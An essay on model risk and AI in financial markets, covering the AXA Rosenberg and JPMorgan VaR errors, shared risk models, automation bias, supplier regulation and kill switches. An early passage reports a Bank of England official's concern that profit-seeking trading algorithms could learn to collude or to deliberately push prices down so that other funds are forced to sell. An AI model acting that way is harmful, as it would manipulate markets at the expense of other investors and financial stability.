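Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, asked in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) whether firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. He warned that widespread use of algorithms with no aim except profit could make markets more correlated and less resilient. He argued that such an algorithm might learn to collude, or learn to profit by making a shock worse, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *boe speech monsters in the deep* (2024). For example, it could sell just before other funds reach their risk limits, push the price down far enough to force them to sell, and then buy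 back cheaply. In 1987, traders did something similar when they sold ahead of the portfolio insurers. Hall thought firms were still cautious about using neural networks to trade because of the risks to themselves.

In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, but that herding could become one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was concerned about autonomous trading agents, which he said could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, the whole committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

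Simulations support Hall's point about collusion. His suggestion that an algorithm would learn to worsen a crash is plausible, but so far it is based on reasoning about incentives rather than on an observed case. It also applies best to algorithms that learn directly from trading profits. The language models in Hansen and Lee's experiment hardly changed their behaviour when the payoffs changed, though an investment firm could train its own agents on profit.

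## How errors hide and judgement weakens inside firms

A firm that relies on a risk platform or an AI agent employs people who are supposed to notice when the output is wrong. For the two-asset fund's VaR of $16.4 million, a modeller chose the correlation and a programmer turned the formula into code. An analyst ran the calculation overnight, a risk manager read the result, and the chief risk officer signed a report comparing it with the client's $18 million limit. The officer could ask why the figure had changed since last month, but she couldn't check the code, and possibly nobody between her and the programmer had checked it either.

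Most people who use these risk figures can only judge whether they look plausible. A VaR of $1.6 billion for a $100 million fund would cause an uproar, but a mistakenly low VaR of $8 million would go unchallenged and give the portfolio manager extra room under her limit. An error that understates risk is therefore likely to last longer than one that overstates it, because the people who see it first have no reason to complain.

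### AXA Rosenberg's missing risks

AXA Rosenberg, a Californian asset manager, used a computer model to choose shares for its clients with very little human involvement. Barr Rosenberg, who had earlier founded the risk-model supplier Barra, co-founded the firm and wrote the original model. *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), an order from the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes how a coding error disabled part of the model.

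One component of the model estimated what each company was worth and another estimated its risk. An optimiser then used both estimates to build a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm installed a new risk component, and two programmers wrote the code to connect it to the optimiser. Some of the risk figures arrived as percentages and others as decimals. The code failed to convert some of them, so the optimiser gave far too little weight to risks that many companies share, such as a whole industry doing badly.

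A portfolio split equally among the shares of 100 companies in one industry shows how much this can matter. Each share has a volatility of 20% from independent events at the company and 15% from events that hit the whole industry. Diversification cuts the company part to 2% (20% divided by the square root of 100) but leaves the industry part at 15%, so the portfolio's volatility is √(2² + 15²), or 15.1%. If the industry figure arrives as 0.15 and the optimiser reads it as 0.15%, the calculated volatility is only 2.0%. The optimiser then applies almost no penalty for filling the portfolio with one industry.

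Clients complained about poor returns and too much exposure to certain industries, but the firm blamed market volatility, which was easy to believe in 2008. In June 2009, after the error had gone undetected for 26 months, an employee found it when he compared the model with a newer version and got unexpected results. He wanted to fix it immediately, but Rosenberg told him and the few others who knew to keep quiet. That October, Rosenberg told the board he was "not aware of significant" mistakes in the model.

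The firm corrected the error in its American portfolios in September 2009 and in the rest by early November. Some members of the committee that approved the September change didn't know it fixed an error. The chief executive found out only in November, when an employee felt compelled to tell him. The firm informed the SEC on 31 March 2010, the day the regulator's examiners arrived, and told clients two weeks later.

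The error affected more than 600 portfolios and cost investors about $217 million. AXA Rosenberg agreed to repay that amount and to pay a $25 million penalty, according to an NYU record of the settlement. Barr Rosenberg accepted a $2.5 million penalty and a ban from the industry, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Nobody was hiding the error for 26 of the roughly 30 months it lasted, although people remember the cover-up. Only Rosenberg and a small group of trusted employees could see all of the code, so few people were in a position to find the mistake, and the clients had no way to test their suspicion, which was correct.

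### JPMorgan's halved volatility

In 2012 the chief investment office of JPMorgan, the largest American bank, lost more than $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether companies repay their debts. Other traders called Bruno Iksil, who built the position, the London Whale because his bets were large enough to move the market. Traders chose these bets, but a risk model made them look safer as they grew.

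The office exceeded its VaR limit in January 2012. The bank raised the limit temporarily and adopted a new VaR model at the end of the month. Staff had to fill in the model's Excel spreadsheets by hand, as Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* reports from the findings of the bank's own task force. JPMorgan approved the model even though its Model Review Group, according to ISG's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013), had noticed this and called the process "error prone".

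One spreadsheet formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the correct result is 0.2 / 2.1, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gives 0.2 / 4.2, or 4.8%. The mistake halves every measured change, and so halves the calculated volatility.

JPMorgan first reported the office's average first-quarter VaR as $67 million, then went back to the old model in May and restated it as $129 million. The new model also used different methods, so the formula error doesn't explain the whole gap. The task force could not establish exactly how much the error had lowered VaR or when it had entered the spreadsheet. The faulty model was in use for just over three months, and the bank found the mistake only after it had decided to drop the model.

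Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) treats the episode as a lesson about spreadsheets. More importantly, the website Forensic Legibility criticises the bank for letting the office propose a change to the measurement that determined whether it was within its limit. The office was also under pressure to keep its reported risk low, according to Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere*. Even if the formula error was an honest mistake, everyone closest to it benefited from the result. The German banks had a similar reason not to question low estimates of default.

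### Why models disagree most in a crisis

JPMorgan used at least four models to judge the same credit position between January 2012 and the following year, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*. A bank can do this partly because there is no single correct VaR. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2016) compared six standard methods by dividing the highest estimate by the lowest. The estimates were mostly close in calm markets but far apart in crises, and the paper found no obvious way to tell which method was best.

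Each method uses the past differently, but in a long calm period this hardly matters, because every stretch of the past looks much the same. Say a $100 million portfolio has had a daily volatility of 1% for years, with returns that follow a bell curve. Then, over five days, it falls 4% three times and rises 4% twice.

| Method for a one-day VaR at 99% confidence | Before the five days | After them |
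|---|---|---|
| Volatility of the last 250 days, all weighted equally | $2.3m | $2.7m |
| Volatility with more weight on recent days | $2.3m | $5.2m |
| Loss at the edge of the worst 1% of the last 250 days | $2.3m | $4.0m |
| Loss at the edge of the worst 1% of the last 1,000 days | $2.3m | $2.5m |

(The method that favours recent days gives the latest one a weight of 6% and shrinks the weight of every earlier day by 6% each day.)

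All four methods are respectable, but after one bad week the highest estimate is twice the lowest. More data can't easily settle which estimate is right, because crises are rare and each one is different. The $5.2 million estimate was sensible if the wild days turn out to be the start of a crash, but if they were a false alarm, it forced investors to sell unnecessarily.

This disagreement between models can reduce forced selling, as a mixture of time windows can. It also helps a risk manager who sees it, because a wide range of estimates is a reason not to trust any single figure. But a firm that runs only one model sees only one figure. If it compares that figure with one from another client of the same supplier, it may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

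### What the model-risk rules require

American regulators issued SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk, in April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan adopted the faulty spreadsheets. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old text, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

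The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the main practices. A bank should have an inventory of its models, detailed enough to understand the risk of each one and of all of them together. It should validate a model, normally before using it, by examining the theory and assumptions and comparing the estimates with actual outcomes. It should then keep monitoring the model as markets change. The bank also needs critics with enough standing to get a model changed. If a model stops working well, the bank can override it by adjusting its output, or rebuild it.

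Comparing estimates with results is especially useful for a bank that can't see a supplier's code. Losses should exceed a one-day VaR at 99% confidence on two or three days in a trading year. If an error halves the estimated volatility, losses will exceed VaR on about 30 days, and the bank should know within a couple of months. If the model assumes a correlation of 0 and the truth is 0.5, as in the two-asset fund, losses will exceed VaR on only about seven days a year, and the bank might need a year or more to tell the error apart from bad luck. If the correlation rises only in a crisis, the comparison won't reveal the error until the crisis arrives.

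The 2026 guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. JPMorgan's VaR spreadsheets would presumably still count as a model because they produced a statistical estimate, but a bank might argue that a separate sheet for preparing the inputs would not.

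The regulators also left out generative and agentic AI because they consider it new and changing quickly. They expect banks to use their existing practices to determine suitable controls. The guidance therefore covers a VaR model, but not an AI agent that uses its output to recommend a sale.

In Britain, the Bank of England's SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways of limiting the damage from a weak model, such as adjusting its output. Each bank must make a senior manager responsible for the whole framework. SS1/23 goes further than the American text by asking banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based calculations that don't count as models. Neither document was written for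 pension funds or independent asset managers such as AXA Rosenberg.

Rules of this kind also depend on someone being willing to say no. JPMorgan's reviewers identified the weakness that mattered, but the bank still put the model into use. Its task force later found that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices.

### How fifty good decisions can make a market worse

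Suppose the staff at fifty banks do everything right. Each bank has built its own VaR model with a typical error of 20%, and the errors are independent. A supplier offers a better model with a typical error of 15%. The validators at each bank test it, find it more accurate, and approve it.

Before the change, the average of the fifty banks' estimates was typically wrong by only 2.8% (20% divided by the square root of 50). Now all the banks make the same error, so the average is typically wrong by 15%. No validator made a mistake, but no validation report includes either figure for the average error, because nobody at any of the banks had to ask what the other 49 were using.

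Validation may even encourage banks to become more alike. The American guidance recommends comparing a model with other models, which is a standard test. A bank whose estimate is far from everyone else's has to explain why, so it has a reason to stay close to the usual figure. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this pressure is, and a good validator would accept a well-argued outlier.

With AI, too, a firm's own validators can't test for harm across the financial system, because they can see only their own firm. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee thinks automated decisions could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each AI system works as its owner intended, according to Business Quarter. *The Mills Review*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, expects the main danger to shift from harm within one firm to harm across the system as firms delegate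 more.

### The traders who checked themselves against the market

Some traders have found a way to learn from other firms' models without seeing them. In *From Dissonance to Resonance*, Beunza and Stark (2012) report on three years of observation in the derivatives trading room of a large investment bank, where they watched traders who bet on whether announced mergers would go through.

A trader of this kind can work backwards from a share price to what her rivals think. Say a buyer has offered $50 a share for a company whose shares would fall to $30 if the deal collapsed. If the shares trade at $45, the market's estimate of the chance of success is:

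(45 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 75%

If her own model gives 90%, her rivals may know about a legal problem she has missed. She looks again and buys more only if she finds nothing. Beunza and Stark found that this habit made the traders more careful and improved their returns.

It failed badly with the merger of General Electric and Honeywell, which the European Commission blocked in July 2001. American regulators had already cleared the deal, and the Commission had never before stopped a merger between two American companies that they had approved. Many traders underestimated the risk that it would do so. Because they had all bought Honeywell shares, the price implied that the deal would probably succeed, and this reassured each of them.

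In the example, if every trader overlooks the same problem and estimates 90%, the price rises to $48. A trader who works backwards from $48 gets 90% and sees no reason to look again. She stands to gain $2 a share if she is right and lose $18 if she is wrong.

These traders used separate models but still shared a blind spot, so using different software would not have protected them. A common risk model could make the problem worse by giving more traders the same blind spot, but Beunza and Stark didn't test that.

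### Why people stop overruling the software

Deferring to a good risk model is often sensible because it is better than most people's hunches, but it becomes a problem when people stop looking for the cases where the model is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave volunteers a simulated flying task. Those with a highly reliable automated aid missed problems that the aid failed to flag, while volunteers without any aid caught most of them. A portfolio manager has more time than a pilot, but she may also assume that a risk doesn't exist if it triggers no alert.

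Skills can also fade, and the best evidence for this comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. No comparable measurement exists for portfolio managers, and the theory in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* assumes that their skills fade but does not show it.

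A firm also has less reason to pay for skills it rarely uses. An asset manager that rents its risk model may gradually lose everyone who could build one. Firms have even less reason to keep such staff where an official estimate sets the capital charge, as it does for American insurers' mortgage securities. A firm may only discover what it has lost when it wants to challenge or leave its supplier.

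A platform is harder to leave when a firm uses it for more than risk measurement, and AI agents could make leaving harder still. Some participants at roundtables summarised by the Bank of England (2026) warned that changing AI suppliers may become more difficult once a firm's core processes rely on agents built on one supplier's models. To switch, the firm has to replace the model and retest every process that depends on it. Until it does, a manager who distrusts the output may decide that complaining is pointless.

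Career risk can also discourage a manager from overriding the model. Suppose she will earn a $10,000 bonus if she overrides it and is right, but lose $200,000 in future pay if she is wrong. If she follows the model and it fails, nobody blames her. Her firm might want her to override it when she is 60% sure, but doing so benefits her only if she is more than 95% sure, because at 95% her expected gain is $9,500 and her expected loss is $10,000.

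Firms can reduce this problem by recording the reasons for each override and judging the decision by what the manager knew at the time. They also need to record when she accepted a bad figure, or following the model will always be safer for her. But overrides can also be bad judgement. Staff in JPMorgan's chief investment office were quite willing to replace a model when it showed too much risk. A firm that makes every override easy will get many like this, so it makes sense to demand much stronger evidence for an override that lets a trader take more risk.

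### Who answers for Aladdin's numbers

BlackRock states in a public disclaimer on marketing material that Aladdin's users take "sole responsibility and liability" for decisions related to its calculations. It warns that the calculations rest on assumptions and historical correlations and may not predict future results. It also reserves the right to change or withdraw functions without notice. A large client may well negotiate a contract that gives it more protection than this disclaimer does.

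Clients can see their own positions, scenarios and limits, and can compare past VaR figures with actual losses. They can also check simple results themselves. Anyone with a spreadsheet can confirm that a two-point rise in interest rates lowers the value of the ten-year bonds in the earlier example by 14.7%. The result for a mortgage bond can't be confirmed this way, because it depends on a forecast of how many homeowners will repay early. A client can question that forecast or buy a second opinion, but can't normally read the proprietary code that produced it.

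There is a fair case for these terms, because BlackRock doesn't know what a client will do with a risk figure, clients choose many of the inputs, and a supplier liable for every investment loss could hardly sell risk software. But a small pension fund without modellers takes responsibility for calculations it can test only from the outside. If BlackRock makes a mistake in a standard model, hundreds of clients could each be responsible for their own decisions, even though none of them could have found the mistake.

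### What British firms let AI agents do

The best recent evidence on how financial firms oversee AI comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 completed the full version, which included questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the answers.

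| What agents do at the firm | Share of full-survey respondents | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Act within set restrictions | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, which requires human approval for some actions | 22% | 23 |
| Act with broad autonomy and little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

(A firm can appear in more than one row.)

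Most agents help employees with office work or coding. No more than 9% of respondents used agents for trading, making payments or approving outcomes for customers, or planned to do so within a year. So autonomous agents are not yet widespread in the markets, at least among these firms. However, the survey counts firms, not the money their agents handle, and two broadly autonomous agents at large banks could matter more than fifty at small insurers.

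Firms know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of their internally developed systems, but only 24% had deep knowledge of suppliers' systems. Of the respondents, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts, and 54% had difficulty applying model-risk principles to suppliers' models. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024.

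Two years earlier, 46% of firms said they only partially understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The 118 firms in that survey answered a broader question, so the two sets of answers can't show whether understanding has improved. In 2026, 94% of full-survey respondents had a firm-wide AI policy or set of standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

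The 22% with conditional autonomy depend on a person to catch an agent's mistakes before it acts. If that person receives 200 requests a day, checking each one for five minutes would take almost 17 hours. In a seven-hour day, she can give each request about two minutes, which may be enough to see that a trade is within its limit but not to find out whether the agent had a good reason for it.

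## What regulators can see and stop

Financial regulators have rules for firms that hold risky investments and for suppliers whose services might fail, but neither set fits a risk platform well. The platform's clients own the investments and bear the losses, so rules on capital and borrowing apply to them and not to the software. Supplier rules can apply to software, but they mainly cover services that stop working.

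Suppose a platform's standard model gets the correlation in the two-asset portfolio wrong, so every client with that portfolio receives a VaR that is too low every morning. The supplier has taken no financial risk and has had no outage. Regulators can question each client about its own use of the model, but they may have no way to deal with the supplier's mistake.

### The American debate over asset managers

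After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that can place a large non-bank firm under Federal Reserve supervision. The council asked the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, to study asset managers. The office's September 2013 report, *Asset Management and Financial Stability*, warned that managers could spread trouble by herding into the same assets, borrowing, and promising quick withdrawals from funds whose assets are slow to sell.

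Asset managers replied that they invest other people's money. If a manager goes bankrupt, its clients still own their shares and bonds and can hire another manager. This is a strong argument against treating BlackRock like a bank, because extra capital at BlackRock wouldn't stop its clients from selling. The argument is weaker for Aladdin, because a client may need years to replace a platform that runs its trading and accounts.

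In 2014 the council also looked at suppliers of risk models, including BlackRock, out of concern that financial firms relied too heavily on the same outside models. That July it shifted its focus from individual asset managers to products and activities across the industry, and it did not designate BlackRock. The American Economic Liberties Project, a think tank critical of large companies, has since proposed separating Aladdin from BlackRock and designating Aladdin as a market utility. In American law that term covers systems that transfer, clear or settle payments and trades between institutions, so the definition would have to be broadened somewhat to include a system that calculates risk.

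In 2022 the SEC tried to oversee suppliers through their clients by proposing a rule requiring investment advisers to vet and report the outside firms that perform their core functions. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

### What the FCA found in 2020

The FCA published its review *Asset management portfolio tools* in January 2020, though accounts of British scrutiny of Aladdin often date it to 2021. The review doesn't name Aladdin or any other product. The Financial Times linked it to Aladdin in the article that Finadium summarised.

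FCA staff visited 10 asset managers and interviewed senior executives, but did not test the software. Some firms relied largely on one supplier's integrated package and worried they could never reverse this choice, because they had organised even their compliance departments around the package. Contracts often had break clauses of two to five years, which firms were very reluctant to use. Several said they had stayed with a supplier mainly because leaving was so hard.

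Firms also tended to assume that any outage would be short, partly because they thought some suppliers were too big to fail. The FCA saw little evidence for this. Firms said a backup good enough for a long outage would be too expensive. Some kept such poor copies of their data that they would soon have lost track of their portfolios.

Many of the ten firms in the sample had chosen a particular risk model partly because they believed that investment consultants, who advise pension funds on hiring managers, expected them to use it. Some therefore used models they weren't fully committed to. The sample is small, but this is direct evidence of how a monoculture can grow even among people who doubt the model. Firms also hadn't always written down when a portfolio manager could overrule the model.

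The FCA treated these findings as problems for each firm to fix. It gave the ten firms feedback and reminded the industry of its existing duties, but in the review it proposed no new rules for the suppliers. The FCA now labels the review historical.

### European and British rules for suppliers

The British rules grew out of concern about cloud computing. HM Treasury's *Critical third parties to the finance* (2022) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud companies and other critical suppliers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw those suppliers more directly. Parliament granted regulators the powers to do so in 2023. The EU wrote similar powers into its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

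| | EU: DORA | UK: critical third parties regime |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in force | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| Who designates suppliers | The EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice |
| First designations | 19 companies, November 2025 | 4 companies, overseen from 13 July 2026 |
| Risk platforms named | None | None |

To decide which technology suppliers to designate as critical, the EU authorities started with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They then assessed how important each supplier was to the financial system, whether it supported critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) from ESMA, the EU's markets authority. A lead overseer can demand information from each designated company,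 inspect it and issue recommendations. Financial penalties are possible in some circumstances.

ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, mostly in cloud computing, telecoms and consulting. BlackRock, MSCI, SimCorp and State Street are not on it. The list does include Bloomberg, which sells the PORT risk system, and LSEG Data and Risk, part of the London Stock Exchange's parent group. But it names companies, not products, so Bloomberg's inclusion doesn't show that regulators consider PORT critical.

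The list gives no reasons for omissions. BlackRock may have been left out because DORA exempts regulated financial firms that provide technology to other financial firms. Whether the exemption applies would depend on which BlackRock company sells Aladdin in Europe.

Britain's four designated critical third parties are Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). All four are also on the EU list. Aladdin runs on Microsoft's cloud, and BlackRock has been adding Amazon's. These designations let regulators investigate a fault in the data centres Aladdin uses, but not a fault in Aladdin itself.

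Even for outages, the lists have gaps. A-Team Insight's *DORA CTPP List Published, But Who's Missing?* points out that some of the most disruptive recent incidents came from companies not on the EU list. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at banks, brokers and exchanges. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, had two outages in late 2025 that affected trading platforms. The authorities may also have limited reach over American companies, as Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, although the list includes some of those companies' European subsidiaries.

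At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would probably meet the EU's criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). One official said that AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework. The authorities haven't yet designated any of these developers or set a timetable.

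A firm may depend on an AI developer without having a contract with it. BlackRock built Aladdin Copilot on OpenAI's models, which it accesses through Microsoft's cloud. An investor that uses Aladdin Copilot might therefore record BlackRock as its supplier and miss its dependence on OpenAI unless it asks further.

### Outages and wrong answers

According to the FCA, British oversight of a designated supplier covers only the resilience of the services it provides to financial firms. The EU framework has much the same aim. Both regimes leave clients responsible for managing their suppliers, so designating BlackRock wouldn't relieve a pension fund of its duty to check Aladdin's figures.

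The FCA has also interpreted the British rules more broadly. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *FCA*, the regulator's update on AI said the regime's concept of a service could include problems with a common AI model, such as biased data or a lack of robustness. On this reading, regulators could examine the output of a supplier's model as well as whether the service is running.

How far that reading could go depends on the kind of error. If a hacker altered the prices used to calculate VaR, the error would come from a security failure, which is clearly a matter of resilience. If a programmer mixed up percentages and decimals, as happened at AXA Rosenberg, the error would be a software fault, and a regulator could reasonably ask how the supplier had tested the code. But if the modellers chose a correlation of 0 after careful study and the next crisis proved them wrong, the software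 would have worked as designed, and it would be hard to call the error an operational failure.

In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that the regime could help as firms come to depend on AI suppliers, but would only partly address some frontier-AI risks. The meeting record doesn't specify those risks. Shared misjudgements are a likely candidate, given how the regulators define their oversight.

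The Committee said that recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft had shown that trouble at one supplier can affect many firms at once. It also welcomed new reporting rules, which take effect on 18 March 2027 and will require regulated firms to tell the British authorities, in a common format, which suppliers they materially depend on. Regulators should then be able to see which suppliers many firms share.

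### Breeden's case against approving everything

Early in 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the British authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It called for AI-specific stress tests and for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year.

The Bank rejected the criticism. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, pointed to its surveys, model-risk principles, meetings with firms and work on simulations. In April she saw no sign that firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but she expected the risks to grow, possibly fast.

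The Bank had been active, but most of the work in Breeden's letter is research, discussion and guidance, and very little of it limits what a firm's AI may do. She agreed that stress tests were valuable, but planned to add AI scenarios to the Bank's existing exercises and did not promise a separate test. The Treasury then designated the cloud companies in July. By early December it had not announced any designation of a specialist AI developer.

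Breeden went further in June, at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she argued that regulators had not written their rules with autonomous agents in mind, and that keeping a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic. AI systems had moved from producing content on request to carrying out long sequences of actions. The length of the software tasks they could complete was doubling about every four months by 2024, compared with every seven months in 2019. She expected the financial system to become faster and more autonomous, though trading firms were still using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

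Her argument is convincing for routine actions. An agent that splits one large order into a thousand small ones can't wait for a person to approve each one. But a person could still approve the order as a whole, or any action above a certain size. Such approvals wouldn't prevent a collective sell-off, because the orders at fifty firms might each be small enough to need no approval. Breeden therefore wanted regulators to ask whether the financial system as a whole could observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm used its models properly.

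BlackRock has argued for principles-based rules, which set a goal and let each firm decide how to achieve it. AI changes quickly, so a rule that prescribed a particular test could be out of date before it took effect. The right safeguards for an agent that summarises documents would also be excessive or useless for one that trades. The Bank has taken a similar approach with its "technology-agnostic" rules, and says firms welcomed them. The weakness of this approach is that a principle usually requires a firm to manage its own risks, which the firm can do well while still adding to a sell-off.

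On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation across the major economies, opened a consultation on 12 sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. If widely followed, the practices should make banks less likely to deploy agents they don't understand, but they are also meant for individual institutions and so have the same weakness.

### Registers, stress exercises and Project Logos

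Regulators could detect such similarities earlier with a register of models. The EU registers list contracts, and Britain's new reporting will cover suppliers. Suppose 30 of 50 investment firms report using the same platform, 12 only for its accounting tools and 18 for its standard risk model. Of those 18, only 7 have limits that force them to sell within days. The supplier's market share is 60%, but at most 14% of the firms are likely to sell because of its risk model.

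To find those seven firms, regulators would need to ask each firm which version of the risk model it uses, what limits it has tied to the model's output, and how close it is to those limits. Regulators would have to keep the answers confidential, or other traders could sell ahead of these firms, as some did ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987.

A register can show which firms share a model, but not what they would do in a crisis. To find that out, the Bank has run stress exercises with more than one round. Firms first report how they would respond to a shock. The organisers add up the answers, estimate the effect on prices, and ask the firms to respond again. Suppose ten funds each plan to sell $20 million of a bond and expect its price to hold. Together they would sell $200 million, and if every $100 million lowers the price by 1%, the price would fall 2%. In the second round, each fund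 has to decide how to respond to that fall.

Exercises like this can reveal a dangerous combination of plans whether or not the firms share a model, as the Bank's exercise did with sterling corporate bonds. But a firm may not know what its AI agents would do, so its employees would be guessing. Regulators could instead have the firms connect their agents to the simulated market and record the trades.

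In a related project, the Bank is already working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) to build a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers, according to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). The researchers will compare the models' decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. They want to learn how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more alike or less alike.

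Researchers can change one condition at a time in a simulation, which is impossible in a real market. They could give every agent the same model and vary only the risk limits, then keep the limits the same and vary the models. This would help check Kohli's finding that shared risk overlays did more damage than shared views. But Project Logos may not include the private instructions and data that real firms give their agents. It was still at an early stage in June 2026, and it is meant for research and cannot stop a trade.

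Breeden suggested that such work could also explore giving agents public goals alongside their clients' goals. An agent might sell $20 million of bonds over five days instead of one when the market is fragile. But if the price keeps falling, the client loses money by waiting, while competitors whose agents give less weight to public goals sell first. A firm would probably accept this only if a rule bound its competitors too.

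### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading when prices fall too far. In the United States, share trading normally pauses for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day and again at 13%, and stops for the rest of the day at 20%. Nobody has to identify the cause first, so the rule works the same way for a faulty AI model, a rumour or a war.

It also misses anything that doesn't move the whole market. The ten investors with the same VaR limit pushed their asset down by 4.1%, which wouldn't trigger a halt even if the asset were the entire index. In August 2007, quantitative funds lost enormous sums while the index was fairly calm. The British pension funds were selling government bonds, which trade mostly through dealers rather than on an exchange. At the Sintra forum, Adrian (2026) warned that circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective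 in private or fragmented markets, just as AI could speed up trading there.

A kill switch stops a particular agent, firm or model. Breeden raised the possibility of one that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the consortium, a group of industry experts and academics convened by the Bank and the FCA, also discussed kill switches for consumers' AI agents, which might change many customers' behaviour at once.

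Stopping only the faulty model lets everyone else carry on, but it can make a price fall worse, because the agents that use the model may be buying more than they sell. Suppose they are about to sell $200 million of a bond and buy $300 million, while other investors want to sell a net $300 million. That leaves $200 million of net sales, and if every $100 million lowers the price by 0.5%, the price falls 1%. If the regulator shuts the model down, net sales rise to $300 million and the price falls 1.5%.

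An agent may also be stopped halfway through a trade. If it has bought shares but not yet sold the futures meant to hedge them, the client is left with an unintended risk. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, argues more broadly that firms can't simply turn off AI systems they have come to depend on, and that a shutdown might cause more disruption. A kill switch is therefore most useful if the firm has rehearsed what its staff will do afterwards and can cancel open orders or close positions without the agent.

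Halting the whole market creates a different problem, because the sellers may still need the cash. Suppose ten funds each owe their lenders $20 million by the evening and had planned to sell shares, which would lower share prices by 1%. If the share market closes for the day, they have to sell something else, perhaps corporate bonds, where every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 2%. If all ten sell bonds, bond prices fall 4%. A fund that owns only shares can't do this and may default.

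Investors may also sell sooner if they fear that a trading halt will trap them. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four trading days, and the authorities suspended it. The approaching limit had probably encouraged investors to sell quickly.

A trading halt helps most when buyers need only a little time. The futures exchange's five-second pause in May 2010 may have given traders enough time to notice that prices made no sense. A 15-minute pause would have done little for the pooled pension funds of 2022, which needed cash from trustees who could take weeks to send it.

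### The price of enforced diversity

Regulators could also try to prevent the similarity, for example by capping the share of the market that may rely on one risk model. Some investors would then have to use a model they consider worse.

Suppose the best model has a typical error of 15%, which is also the market's error if everyone uses it, as in the fifty-bank example. A cap now forces half the market, by value, to use a second model. With e₁ and e₂ for the two models' typical errors and ρ for the correlation between them, the typical error of the average becomes:

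½ × √(e₁² + e₂² + 2 × ρ × e₁ × e₂)

| Typical error of the second model | Average error if the models' errors are independent | Average error at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 15.2% |
| 30% | 16.8% | 19.8% |

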